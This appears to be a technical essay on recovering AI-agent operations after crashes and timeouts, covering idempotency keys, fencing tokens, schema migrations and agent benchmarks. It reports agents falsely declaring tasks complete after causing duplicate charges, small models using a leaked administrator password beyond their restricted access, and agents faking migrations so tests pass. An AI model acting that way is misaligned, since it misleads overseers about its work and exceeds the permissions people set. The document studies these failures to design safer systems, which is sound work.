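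The new labels may be wrong too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI, and Sufi then rated a sample of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The sample included every tool labelled restorable or compensable but only 34 of the 333 labelled as having no effect, so the share of matches across the whole registry may differ. The 118 differences therefore count disagreements between two sets of labels and don't measure how many hints are wrong.

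This is difficult partly because a tool's name doesn't show whether its effect can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They also had an agent edit a file and then added a later change by somebody else. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased both changes. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged and asked a person to decide.

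A label can reflect some of this if it depends on the details of the call. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier starts from the worst thing a tool can do and lowers the class only for specific harmless uses, such as previewing an edit without saving it. It treats an unknown tool as irreversible, the opposite of RAC's default. This stricter rule can stall the agent. If a harness holds back a call that creates an invoice, the agent doesn't get the invoice number it needs for the next step, and somebody has to correct the label or approve the call.

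People can also use reversibility labels directly. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that marks each action an agent takes on screen as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When a user asks for a rollback, TaskVM first shows which effects it can't compensate automatically. In a study with 37 participants, users felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface, even though both replayed the same actions.

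The company that runs a service usually knows best what its operations do. Mraz and colleagues want every operation to declare whether it only reads, whether it is idempotent and whether it is reversible, and to name the operation that reverses it. The old billing service could then declare that it keeps deleted accounts for 30 days and specify how to restore one. With that information, the harness could treat step 5 as compensable and would have to hold back only one call in the move, the email.

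## Recovering after a crash or a timeout

Staging delays the email and the deletion, but the £200 credit still goes out immediately. If that request times out, the money may have arrived, may still be on its way or may never arrive. If the agent sends the request again and the first one went through, the new account receives £400. If the agent carries on and the request was lost, step 3 sets the customer's only balance to zero.

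Even a better model can't infer from the timeout which case has occurred, because the timeout looks the same in all three cases. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes two solutions. The service can let the agent check which case applies, for example through a status query, or it can make one action safe in every case, so that the agent doesn't need to know.

### How an idempotency key works

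An idempotency key takes the second way. It is an identifier that accompanies a request so that the service carries it out at most once. For step 2, it works like this:

1. The harness creates a key, say "move-17-credit", and saves it to disk together with the exact request.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. The service looks for the key in its records and doesn't find it. It stores the key and credits £200.
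4. The service stores its reply next to the key and sends it, but the reply gets lost.
5. After the timeout, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
6. The service finds the key, leaves the balance alone and returns the stored reply.

If the first request was lost, the service has not yet received the key when the second request arrives, so it credits the money then. If the first request is only delayed and the second arrives before it, the service credits the money for the second and ignores the first. The harness can therefore resend the request until it gets an answer.

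The service can also crash halfway through a request. If it keeps its balances and keys in one database, it can change both in a single transaction. This is harder if it has to call another company. Brandur's *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* describes an app that books a ride, charges the passenger's card through the payment company Stripe and emails a receipt. The app groups its database changes into transactions before and after the card charge. Each transaction also stores a recovery point, the name of the stage the request has reached. A retry with the same key continues from there, and if it has to repeat the charge, it can use a second key that Stripe recognises.

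Brandur considers the app committed to finishing the operation once it has changed anything in another company's system, because it can't roll that change back. The app keeps the original request so that a background program can finish the job even if the passenger's phone never reconnects.

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe rejects a repeated idempotency key if the rest of the request has changed. A restarted agent that reuses a key but words its request slightly differently would get an error, so the harness should resend the saved request instead of asking the model for a new one. The older version of Stripe's API also stores server errors and returns the same error to every retry, while the newer version tries to complete the failed work.

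Keys also expire. Stripe's older interface may delete them after 24 hours and then treats a repeated request as new. Chargebee, a subscription billing service, recognises a repeated request for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. An agent that crashes on Friday evening and resends its credit on Monday morning could therefore pay the customer twice. If the key may have expired, the harness should check the balance before it resends anything. The original request is unlikely to still be in transit by then, so the balance should show whether it went through.

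### What agents do after a timeout

Li measured how agents cope with such uncertainty in LIMBO, a simulated workplace with services for billing, email, social media, support tickets, databases and software deployment. A program attaches a fault to one particular call and keeps a hidden ledger of what the services really did. The grading uses this ledger, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Li tested nine models from five companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and ran some of them in three widely available harnesses as well as a minimal one. The study covers 25,930 episodes and twelve kinds of fault. In eight of them, the reply hides what happened:

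| What the agent receives | What the service does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing | Check, then resend |
| Timeout | Carries out the request, but the reply gets lost | Check, don't resend |
| Timeout | Carries out the request 90 seconds later | Resend with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | Carries out the request between 40 seconds and 2 hours later | Resend with the same key |
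| Server error | Nothing | Check, then resend |
| Server error | Carries out the request anyway | Check, don't resend |
| Timeout on a batch | Carries out the first half | Check, then send only the rest |
| Success | Carries out the request twice because the network delivered it twice | None afterwards; only a key in the first request prevents it |

The other four are clear errors that change nothing, such as a temporary outage or a limit on the number of requests.

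After a lost reply, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before resending. Li's pooled rate for two weaker models was 18%. After a misleading server error, the rates rose to 8% for the strongest models and 47% for the weaker two. But the six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes when the request arrived 90 seconds late, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice.

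Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests. If a service accepts no keys and adds £200 for every request it receives, an agent can't tell whether its first request was lost or delayed, because every query returns the same answer until the request arrives. An agent that always finishes the job when the first request is lost must resend at some point. If the request is only delayed, but arrives after that point, the agent will still resend, and the service will add the £200 twice. An agent that never resends avoids the duplicate, but the customer doesn't get the money if the first request was lost.

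Without a key, the agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can take to arrive. If that is two minutes and the service's records lag by another 30 seconds, the agent can wait two and a half minutes, check the records, and safely resend if the request isn't there. Few services publish such a limit.

The agents in LIMBO often waited the wrong length of time. The simulated Sent folder, for example, can lag by two minutes. If an email goes out 90 seconds late, it may not appear there until three and a half minutes after the request. An agent that checks after two minutes finds nothing and sends the email again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request caused a duplicate, and nearly all of them were using services whose records lag.

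The strongest models caused duplicates in 28% of the episodes with a hidden change when they could query up-to-date records, and in 31% when the records lagged. When the service offered no way to check, they caused duplicates in 13%, because they asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of those episodes. A query that can't reveal late requests can therefore do harm, because agents trust an empty result.

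### Waiting compared with keys

Li also had the harness do the waiting. It held back a repeated request for a fixed time, checked, and let the request through only if it found no sign of the first one. Four models took part, and every episode contained a late request. The table gives the share of episodes in which each action happened exactly once, and the average simulated length of an episode:

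| Policy | 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% (2.9 minutes) | 34% (2.8 minutes) |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% (3.2 minutes) | 42% (2.9 minutes) |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% (3.8 minutes) | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 minutes) | 67% (6.1 minutes) |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% (49.9 minutes) |
| Every service accepts keys, and the harness adds them | 93% (1.5 minutes) | 94% (1.5 minutes) |

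Waiting is better than using keys when the delay has a short, known limit, and waiting needs no change to the service. When delays vary widely, even waiting an hour isn't enough, while keys work about equally well in both cases.

The effect of keys was just as clear across the full range of faults. LIMBO normally accepts keys for only two of the eleven kinds of request that need one. When Li made it accept keys for all eleven and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without help from the harness.

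The remaining duplicates came from careless use of keys. In the late-request episodes, agents retried 432 requests with the original key, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. The harness should therefore create one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies.

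A harness can also make matters worse. Many programs automatically repeat a request after a timeout. When Li added this to the harness, the share of episodes without duplicates or missing work fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness resent the request before the model could check. Another version told the model that the harness would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

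Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes in which they had caused a duplicate. In 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. A lock-in therefore can't rely on the agent's report to decide whether an operation is finished. Wang found that giving agents a way to verify the outcome reduced incorrect final reports by 27.8 percentage points across three models, although GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve because it already reported cautiously.

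LIMBO's services are simulated, and each test forces a fault, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cause duplicates in ordinary work. They are probably too low in one respect, because every task ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. The proof about late requests doesn't depend on the simulation.

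### Durable execution and the missing result

Keys make it safe to repeat a single call. After a crash, the agent's software also has to find out which calls it had already made. Durable execution, the method behind Cloudflare Workflows, logs the result of every step and reads the log back when the program reruns.

If the billing program crashes after step 2, for example, it reads the new account's number and the credit confirmation from the log, then sets the old balance to zero.

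This fails if the crash comes after the service has credited the money but before the program has stored the result. The log then shows at most that the step began. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two settings for this case, and its sample code shows when to use each. By default, a step runs at least once, so the system may repeat it, which suits idempotent updates. For a card payment, the sample code sets the step to run at most once and turns retries off. This prevents a double payment, but somebody may have to find out whether the customer paid at all. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both guarantees as fairly simple and exactly-once execution as harder, and recommends idempotency keys.

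*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more cautious design for software that runs agents that persist between tasks. The system records an intended action before it sends the request. If it crashes before the outcome is confirmed, it marks the outcome as unknown. On restart, it may query the service for a receipt if the service allows this. Otherwise it flags the task as needing attention. It does not repeat the request or treat the action as never having happened.

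### Replay when a model chooses the steps

Durable execution relies on the program repeating the same steps in the same order when it runs again, which a language model may not do. The agent might open a new account in the first run, then decide after the restart to reuse an old, inactive one. The stored result for "open the account" then no longer fits, and the agent could credit a second account with another £200.

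Mraz and colleagues therefore propose storing every model output as well as every tool result. The harness can then replay the agent's earlier decisions instead of having the model make them again. This restores the information the agent had at the time of the crash, but it doesn't show what happened to a call that was still running.

LogAct, a system built by Balakrishnan and colleagues, uses one process to talk to the model and another to carry out its actions, and the two recover separately. Before each action, LogAct stores the model's output and the intended action in a log on other machines. After a crash, the process that talks to the model can replay the log, because replaying a conversation has no side effects. The process that carries out actions doesn't repeat any of them, but notes in the log that it has restarted. The model then reads the log, inspects the outside systems and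 decides whether to roll back or forward. Only one action runs at a time, so at most one has an unknown outcome.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with an agent that computed checksums, short fingerprints of files, for 2,000 folders. One run was so slow that they stopped it after 1,184 folders. They gave a second agent the list of the first one's intended actions and told it to continue without repeating work and to fix whatever had made the run slow. It counted 1,184 lines in the output file, replaced the slow code and processed the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

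That repair is impressive, but it comes from a single run of a task in which repeated work would have done no harm. The output file also showed exactly how far the first agent had got. If the credit in step 2 has timed out, the replacement agent can query the balance, but it then faces the problem of the late request. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't guarantee that this kind of recovery leaves a clean state.

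*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is for an agent that is still running but has made mistakes. It saves the agent's context and working folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent try another way. It reuses the logged results of earlier calls instead of repeating the calls.

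On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also had the agent retry 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, starting from the point of failure. The agent rescued 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

In another of their tests, they restored the context but left the files as they were, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% the agent reached without any rewinding. AgentRewind always leaves outside services as they are, because it can restore only the working folder. If the billing agent rewinds to before step 2, the £200 remains in the new account, but the restored context no longer contains the credit. Unless the agent's note mentions it, the agent is likely to pay the money again. A harness should therefore refuse to rewind past a call to an outside service until somebody has compensated it, or at least add the call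 to the note automatically.

Mraz and colleagues want to record this kind of information for every task in a "state footprint", which covers everything the task has read or changed in the agent's own context, the software that coordinates the agents and outside services. After a crash, the coordinating software would give this record to a fresh agent, which could repair the partial work. It would discard only results that depended on the failed change, so unrelated tasks could continue. For the billing move, the footprint would list the old balance of £200, the number of the new account and a credit that has had no reply.

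The coordinating software would also derive idempotency keys from the task's identifier, so the fresh agent would send the same key for the credit as the one it replaced. This works only if both agents' requests count as the same step, even if one agent calls it a credit and the other a transfer. The proposal is sensible but untested. Mraz and colleagues ran experiments on agents that interfere with each other's work, not on recovery from crashes. They also leave open when the software should roll back and when it should let an agent attempt a repair.

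### Resuming a call and remembering it

A service can support recovery with resumable calls and durable state, which are easy to confuse. A resumable call has a lasting identifier that the agent can use to check on the call and continue it after an interruption. Durable state is a record of the call that survives when the process handling it loses the contents of its memory.

Wang tested resumable calls and durable state separately with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair of runs used the same model, task and fault, and differed only in whether the tool had the feature being tested. In one workload, a call was interrupted but still existed. Agents recovered in all 72 runs with resumable calls and in none of the 72 matching runs without them. In the other workload, the process lost its memory, and the result for durable state was the same.

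A difference of 100 percentage points is less surprising than it sounds, because recovery from each fault required the missing feature. Wang does not present the figures as an estimate of how often such faults occur. But the test does show that resumable calls and durable state can't replace each other, because the tools that lacked one still had the other. An agent can't use a transfer's number to continue it if the service has lost its record of the transfer, and that record is of little help if the agent has no way to ask for it.

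### Who takes over

Another worker can't continue an agent's work until something detects that the agent has stopped running. The usual sign is a missing heartbeat, a signal that a running process sends at regular intervals. Each heartbeat can renew a lease, which is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. If the harness renews a 30-second lease on the billing move every ten seconds and then crashes, another worker has to wait at most 30 seconds after the last renewal to take over.

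A worker can still be alive after its lease expires. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that acquires a lease and then freezes while its programming language cleans up memory. The lease expires and another program takes over, but then the first one resumes and writes its data without detecting the pause. HBase, a distributed database, used to have this bug. An agent could do the same if its computer went to sleep while the agent was waiting for the model. Checking the lease just before each write isn't enough, because the freeze can come between the check and the write.

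A fencing token solves this. It is a number that rises each time somebody acquires the lease:

1. Agent A acquires the lease on the billing move and receives token 33.
2. A's computer freezes, and the lease expires.
3. Agent B takes over, receives token 34 and sends it to the old billing service.
4. A wakes up and tries to set the old balance to zero with token 33. The service has already seen 34, so it rejects the request.

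The documentation of Hazelcast, a system for sharing data among several machines, describes the same sequence. etcd, a data store that many programs use for locks, comes with two small programs that let developers see both the fault and the fix in action. B should send its token to each service before it reads any balances. Otherwise A could still change a balance after B has read it.

Fencing is still necessary with idempotency keys. Suppose B has rolled back the move, returning the customer's £200 to the old account. If A then resumes and sends a request to set that balance to zero, the request will carry a key that the service has no record of. The service would carry out the request, and the customer would lose the money.

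Fencing works only if the service checks the tokens, and an agent can't add that check to another company's service. The harness can instead send all requests through a gateway that rejects old tokens. This stops A from making new requests, but a request that has already left the gateway may still arrive late, so the harness also needs keys.

LogAct fences off an old process without relying on clocks. Before a new process starts communicating with the model, it adds an entry to the log naming itself as the one in charge. If this entry is number 9 and the old process then adds an intended action as number 10, every other process ignores number 10. When replacing the process that carries out the actions, however, Balakrishnan and colleagues still depend on outside services to block the old one or tolerate repeated requests.

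A heartbeat also shows only that a process is running. The harness can keep renewing the lease while the model repeats the same steps without getting anywhere. In the checksum test, the slow agent was running and even making progress, and only a time limit revealed the problem. Every operation should therefore have its own deadline that heartbeats can't extend.

### What to do at the deadline

When the deadline passes or a new worker takes over, the worker can roll the operation back, roll it forward, or freeze it and call a person. The operation's designer should choose in advance, because agents don't reliably become more careful when more is at stake. In LIMBO, agents repeated irreversible requests without checking in 9.6% of the relevant episodes and reversible requests in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

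For the billing move, the following defaults make sense:

| State at the deadline | Default |
|---|---|
| The new account is open, and nobody has sent the credit | Roll back by closing the account |
| The credit has no reply, and the service accepts keys | Resend it with the same key, then decide as in the next row |
| The service has confirmed the credit, and nobody has tried step 3 | Roll forward if the old balance is still £200, otherwise roll back |
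| The credit has no reply, and the service accepts no keys | Freeze and call a person |
| The old balance is zero | Roll forward |

Rolling back is right as long as every completed step has a reliable compensating action and nobody has acted on the changes. It is also the simplest default, since the worker doesn't have to know how to finish the task. But it is dangerous if the credit may still be on its way, because the withdrawal may run before the credit arrives. If the credit request has an idempotency key, the worker should resend it with the same key until the service confirms the credit, and only then withdraw the money.

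Rolling forward is right once the remaining steps are certain to succeed eventually, as they are after step 3. The worker should use the saved requests, but it must check that the facts they were based on are still true. If the customer has spent £50 from the old account since the agent read the balance, finishing the move as planned would leave the customer with £50 too much.

The worker should freeze when it can't find out what happened and a wrong guess would be expensive, or when it can go neither forward nor back. Suppose a clerk's time costs £10, and the worker thinks there is a 30% chance that a £200 credit went through. Resending it would cost the company £60 on average (0.3 × £200), while carrying on without resending would cost the customer £140 on average (0.7 × £200). Calling the clerk is cheaper than either, and would be unless the worker were more than 95% sure whether the credit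 went through. A duplicate of the email in step 4 would do almost no harm, so the worker should just send it again.

A frozen operation isn't safe yet. If the credit did go through, the customer can spend £400 before the clerk responds. The worker should put a hold on the new account before it stops, if the service allows that, and give the clerk the saved request, its key and the time it was sent. The simulated operator in LIMBO always knew what had happened and normally answered within 15 minutes. A real clerk may have to ask the billing company, so the frozen operation needs a second deadline, after which the case goes to somebody else.

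## Migrations that pass through mixed states

A company that replaces its billing service has to move all its customers. At five seconds each, 10,000 customers take almost 14 hours. Moving them in a single transaction would lock each moved balance until the end, so by the afternoon most customers couldn't pay for anything, and an error at customer 9,999 would undo everything. The company therefore has to keep trading while some customers are in the old service and others are in the new one. It also has to run old and new versions of its checkout together, because nobody can update every server at the same instant.

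A migration can take hours or weeks, and during that time the system is in a mixed state, with both the old and new forms in use. If the migration breaks, some tools block further changes until somebody repairs it. The alternative is to plan the migration so that every mixed state is safe, which allows it to stop at any point.

### The dirty flag

A database's schema is its structure of tables and columns. Developers usually change it with numbered SQL files, which a migration tool runs in order, recording the number of the latest one. The popular migration tool golang-migrate marks the database as "dirty" before running each file and removes the mark when the file succeeds. If the SQL fails or the process dies, the mark stays. *golang migrate dirty secret* (2025), by Atlas, the vendor of a rival tool, gives the example of a MySQL file with a stray comma. The developer corrects the comma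 and runs the tool again, but it stops with the error "Dirty database version 20250403065350. Fix and force version."

The flag blocks only further migrations. The shop's programs can still read and write the half-changed tables, so the flag does not protect customers in the meantime.

Anyone with the database password can clear the mark with the `force` command, which also sets the version number to whatever the user chooses. Langfuse's *self hosting clickhouse handling failed migrations* tells operators to find out first whether the migration was partly applied or not applied at all, which the tool does not check. Ory's *talos migrate force* warns that its version of the command rewrites the number without inspecting the schema.

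Suppose migration 16 adds a column called `moved_to` to the accounts table and then creates a table of transfers, and the process dies between the two. Both obvious numbers are wrong:

| Forced version | What the tool does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Runs migration 16 again | The column already exists, so the migration fails and the database is dirty again |
| 16 | Continues with migration 17 | The transfers table never comes into being, and the first program that needs it fails |

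Somebody has to remove the column by hand and then force version 15, or create the missing table and force version 16. The error message is risky for an agent because it includes the way to bypass the block, and an agent in a hurry can force the version without repairing the schema. People are tempted to do this too. One GitHub user asked for an `--ignore-dirty` option because forcing versions by hand was inconvenient in automatic deployments. That option would remove the only point at which anybody looks at the schema. A harness can let the agent inspect and repair the tables, but it should reserve `force` for a program that has compared the actual schema with the one expected for that version.

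*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses a customer migration in PostgreSQL to test a stricter block, which lets a new worker continue only if a saved record confirms the outcome of the previous step. The block stopped the new worker in all five runs where the first worker exited before the commit, and in all five where the first worker had committed the data but not yet saved the record. It let the new worker continue in all five runs where the record had been saved. In the second case, the migration step was complete, so the block was a false alarm. A false alarm is better than wrongly letting the worker continue, because checking a finished step takes a few minutes, while building on an unfinished one can do much more harm.

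### Databases that can roll back a schema change

Some databases can avoid the half-applied file. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran a script that opened a transaction, deleted the orders table and rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit any open transaction before they change a schema, so the rollback couldn't restore it. SQL Server can roll back most schema changes, but Oracle can't.

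On PostgreSQL, a developer should therefore put the whole file in one transaction. If the migration fails, the dirty flag may remain, but the schema returns to the previous version. Some operations, such as deleting a whole database, can't run inside a PostgreSQL transaction. On MySQL, where a single schema change is atomic but a group is not, it's safer to put one change in each file.

The ability doesn't help once a change has been committed. Another mistake that Kaya and colleagues scripted, a migration that fails midway, destroyed protected rows on all four databases. The rows were recovered only when the researchers had set up a backup beforehand.

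### Installers, rebases and Terraform

Debian and Ubuntu Linux install software with dpkg, which first unpacks a package's files and then configures them. If the power fails between these steps, apt, the tool most people use to run dpkg, will not install or remove anything else until an administrator runs `dpkg --configure -a`, which finishes the interrupted installation. Programs that were already working continue to run. Impatient administrators sometimes delete dpkg's lock file instead, and if the first installer is still running, two installers then write to the same package database.

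Git's rebase command rebuilds a series of saved changes, or commits, on top of a newer version of the code. When a commit conflicts with the newer version, Git stops and waits for `--continue`, `--skip` or `--abort`. Until then it won't start another rebase, though it still accepts new commits. Anyone who can write to the folder can end the rebase with `--quit` or by deleting the directory that holds the list of remaining commits. The working copy then contains only part of the rebuilt series, and new commits made on top of it belong to no branch, so an agent that forgets the rebase may later be unable to find them. The original series is still intact, because Git moves the branch to the rebuilt commits only at the end.

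Terraform locks its state file during an apply, the step that builds the infrastructure. The lock stops anyone else from applying changes with the same state file, but not from changing the infrastructure through Amazon's website. An article on freeCodeCamp describes an automated job that hits its 60-minute limit after creating three firewall rules. The job stops before creating the database setting that comes next or updating the state file, and it leaves the lock behind. Anyone with write access to the stored state can clear the lock with `terraform force-unlock` and the lock's identifier. If the apply that held the lock is still running, it and any new apply will both write to the state file, and whichever finishes last can erase the other's entries.

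If the state file doesn't list the three rules, the next run won't detect and skip them, contrary to what the same article claims. Terraform looks up only the resources in its state, and elsewhere the article describes it planning to build an unrecorded network a second time. Grigorev's duplicates arose this way. Usually less is missing from the state file, because Terraform saves it during the run. After an ordinary cancellation, Terraform waits for running calls to finish, records what exists and marks as "tainted" any resource whose creation failed partway, so that the next apply replaces it. After a hard kill, somebody should compare the account with the state file and import whatever is missing before anyone applies again.

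Anyone with ordinary access can override any of these blocks with a single command, and an agent usually has that access. Restricting the agent's account may not be enough. Kaya and colleagues ran small open models with restricted database accounts and left an administrator's password in an application table. A model saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them. In 18 of those 24, the model was trying to add a required currency field to the orders, which its own account had no permission to do. Stronger models may behave differently, but a block on migrations needs to cover every credential the agent can reach.

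### Expand and contract

The other approach, which developers call expand and contract, makes blocking unnecessary. They add the new form next to the old one, keep both up to date for a while, and then remove the old one. This approach requires control over the programs that use the billing services, but not over the services' internals.

| Stage | What changes | If the work stops here | Way back |
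|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | Each customer gets an account in the new service, with no balance yet | The old service does everything | Delete the new accounts |
| 2. Write to both | Every program that changes an old balance also sends the result to the new service | As before, with a few balances in the new service | Stop the second write |
| 3. Copy | A background job fills in the remaining balances | Some customers have a copy that nobody uses | Discard the copies |
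| 4. Switch reads | Programs use the new balance and still write to both services | Both services are complete | Switch the reads back |
| 5. Remove | Programs stop writing to the old service, and the company then deletes the old accounts | The old balances are out of date or gone | Copy the changes back, or restore a backup |

During stage 3, a customer can have £200 in each service, which was the most dangerous state in the five-step version. It is harmless here because only the old service approves payments, so the second £200 is a copy that nobody can spend. If the agent running the job disappears after 4,000 customers, its successor can look up which accounts still lack a balance and continue.

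The programs must begin writing to both services before the job copies the balances, or the new service will miss every payment made in between. Even in this order, the job can read a balance of £200 just before the customer spends £50, then overwrite the new balance of £150 that the checkout has already sent. Each change should therefore carry a version number, and the new service should ignore any balance with a lower version number than the balance it holds.

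Stage 2 also reintroduces the risk that a program crashes between its two writes. An outbox handles most such cases, but a program should still compare all 10,000 pairs of balances before stage 4, because that is the last point at which a mistake in the new service affects nobody.

Stage 4 is the most delicate. If the checkout already uses the new balance while the phone app still uses the old one, each can approve a payment of £150 from the same £200. Every program should therefore consult one table that names the service in charge of each customer. The company can then let a customer's payments in progress finish and switch that customer by changing one row.

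Switching back becomes harder at the start of stage 5, before anyone has deleted anything. Once a payment reaches only the new service, the old balances are wrong, and switching back requires copying data from the new service to the old one. It makes sense to spend a week or two in stage 4, and to send the email only when the company is sure it won't switch back.

Migrating through mixed states requires extra code in every program and weeks of double writes, and it weakens the incentive to finish. A migration that has stalled in stage 3 does no harm, so people may not notice it. The migration no longer needs a lock-in to be safe, but someone still has to be responsible for finishing it by a set date.

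### How F1 adds an index

Google built this approach into F1, the database behind its advertising business. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes hundreds of servers that share one store of data, each with its own copy of the schema in memory. Google has no reliable list of running servers, so it can't switch them all to a new schema at once, and taking even part of the database offline would cost it revenue.

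Suppose the billing database gets a new index that lists accounts by email address. A server that already has the new schema adds an account and its index entry. Another server then deletes the account but leaves the entry behind, because it still uses the old schema, which lacks the index. A search of the index then returns an account that no longer exists.

F1 avoids this with two states between "absent" and "public". In the delete-only state, a server removes index entries when necessary but never creates any, and it doesn't read the index. In the write-only state it creates and removes entries as usual but still doesn't read them. When all servers are in the write-only state, a background job, the backfill, adds entries for the older accounts. Only then does the index become public. Servers can be in two neighbouring states at the same time without doing harm:

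| Neighbouring states | Why they are compatible |
|---|---|
| Absent and delete-only | No server creates entries, so none can outlive its account |
| Delete-only and write-only | Some servers create entries, and all the others know how to remove them. Entries are missing for many accounts, but no server reads the index |
| Write-only and public | Every server keeps the index up to date, and the backfill has added the older entries, so searches find every account |

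Skipping a state breaks this. If some servers were in the absent state and others in write-only, the leftover entry from the example could occur again. If some were in delete-only and others in public, one server could add an account without an index entry and another could search the index and miss it. The design document of CockroachDB (2015), another distributed database, adopts F1's states and explicitly forbids jumping from delete-only to public.

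The method depends on having at most two states in use at once, and those two must be neighbours. Each F1 server holds a lease of a few minutes on its schema and shuts down if it can't renew the lease. Google publishes at most one new state per lease period, and the storage layer rejects writes based on an expired schema. As a result, a change that needs no backfill takes 10 to 20 minutes.

The backfill is too large to be atomic, so Rae and colleagues made it idempotent and able to resume. It also skips any row that a user has changed since the backfill began. If the job dies, the index stays write-only, which slows writes slightly but doesn't make query results wrong. Similarly, if PostgreSQL fails partway through building an index without blocking writes, it marks the index as invalid and doesn't use it for searches, though it may still have to update it.

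Rae and colleagues proved that each step is safe, and while writing the proof they found two subtle bugs in the system Google was already running. They examined ten weeks of logs from about 1,500 servers, covering 19 schema changes. The median write took 179 milliseconds during a change and 107 at other times, while the median query was only 3.5% slower. These slowdowns seem acceptable for a database that has to stay online.

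The proof works in both directions, so F1 can remove an index by going through the same states in reverse. The database can easily restore an index at any point by recalculating it from the accounts. But when F1 removes a column of original data, such as each customer's credit limit, the first server to reach the delete-only state stops storing limits for new accounts, and no later step can recover them. As in the billing migration, the change becomes hard to undo when the system stops writing the old form, which happens before the deletion.

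### Seven servers out of eight

Knight Capital, an American stock broker, had no plan for a mixed state when it updated its order router in the summer of 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, and began installing the code in stages on 27 July. A technician forgot to install it on one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a check.

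The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never removed it from the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

The forgotten server did no damage until orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August. The seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending out small orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

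Meanwhile, Knight's staff looked for the cause on the live system. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flagged orders kept coming and now activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Rolling back made things worse because it reversed only half of the change. The code returned to its old version, but incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense. To roll back safely, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders first.

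In F1's terms, the old and new code were not compatible as consecutive versions, because the same flag did different things in each. An intermediate version without Power Peg would have solved this. Knight could have removed Power Peg from all eight servers, confirmed that it was gone, and only then installed the code that reused the flag. A server that missed the second update would then have had no Power Peg to start. Removing Power Peg was also the last stage of an earlier change and was nine years overdue.

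A lock-in that made the router refuse flagged orders until all eight servers reported the same version would also have been enough. The SEC points to a simpler measure, a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation. It also faults Knight for giving its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's computers had sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

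### How often agents leave a migration unfinished

Most recent tests give agents a code repository to migrate. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 open-source projects, with tasks such as rewriting a C library in Rust. Agents had 6 to 30 hours for each. The researchers ran eight models at various effort settings, 520 runs in all, and first checked whether the old technology was gone from the code and the build.

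An automated judge found no genuine migration in 180 of the 520 runs (35%). Claude Opus 5 failed this check in 12 of its 100 runs, and the other seven models failed it in 168 of 420. Some of these agents had changed almost nothing, and others had put a thin layer of new code around the old. Hong and colleagues also describe half-done migrations, in which some rewritten functions still call the old ones, but they don't count them separately. The judge was slightly stricter than two human reviewers. In a sample of 156 runs, it accepted 77 migrations as genuine and they accepted 89.

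Thirty of the 180 unfinished migrations passed every behavioural test, because the old code was still in use and the tests came from that code. Such tests can pass whether a migration is complete or never started, so the final check has to confirm both that the new form works and that nothing still depends on the old one. For the billing move, that means comparing balances and searching the logs for programs that still call the old service.

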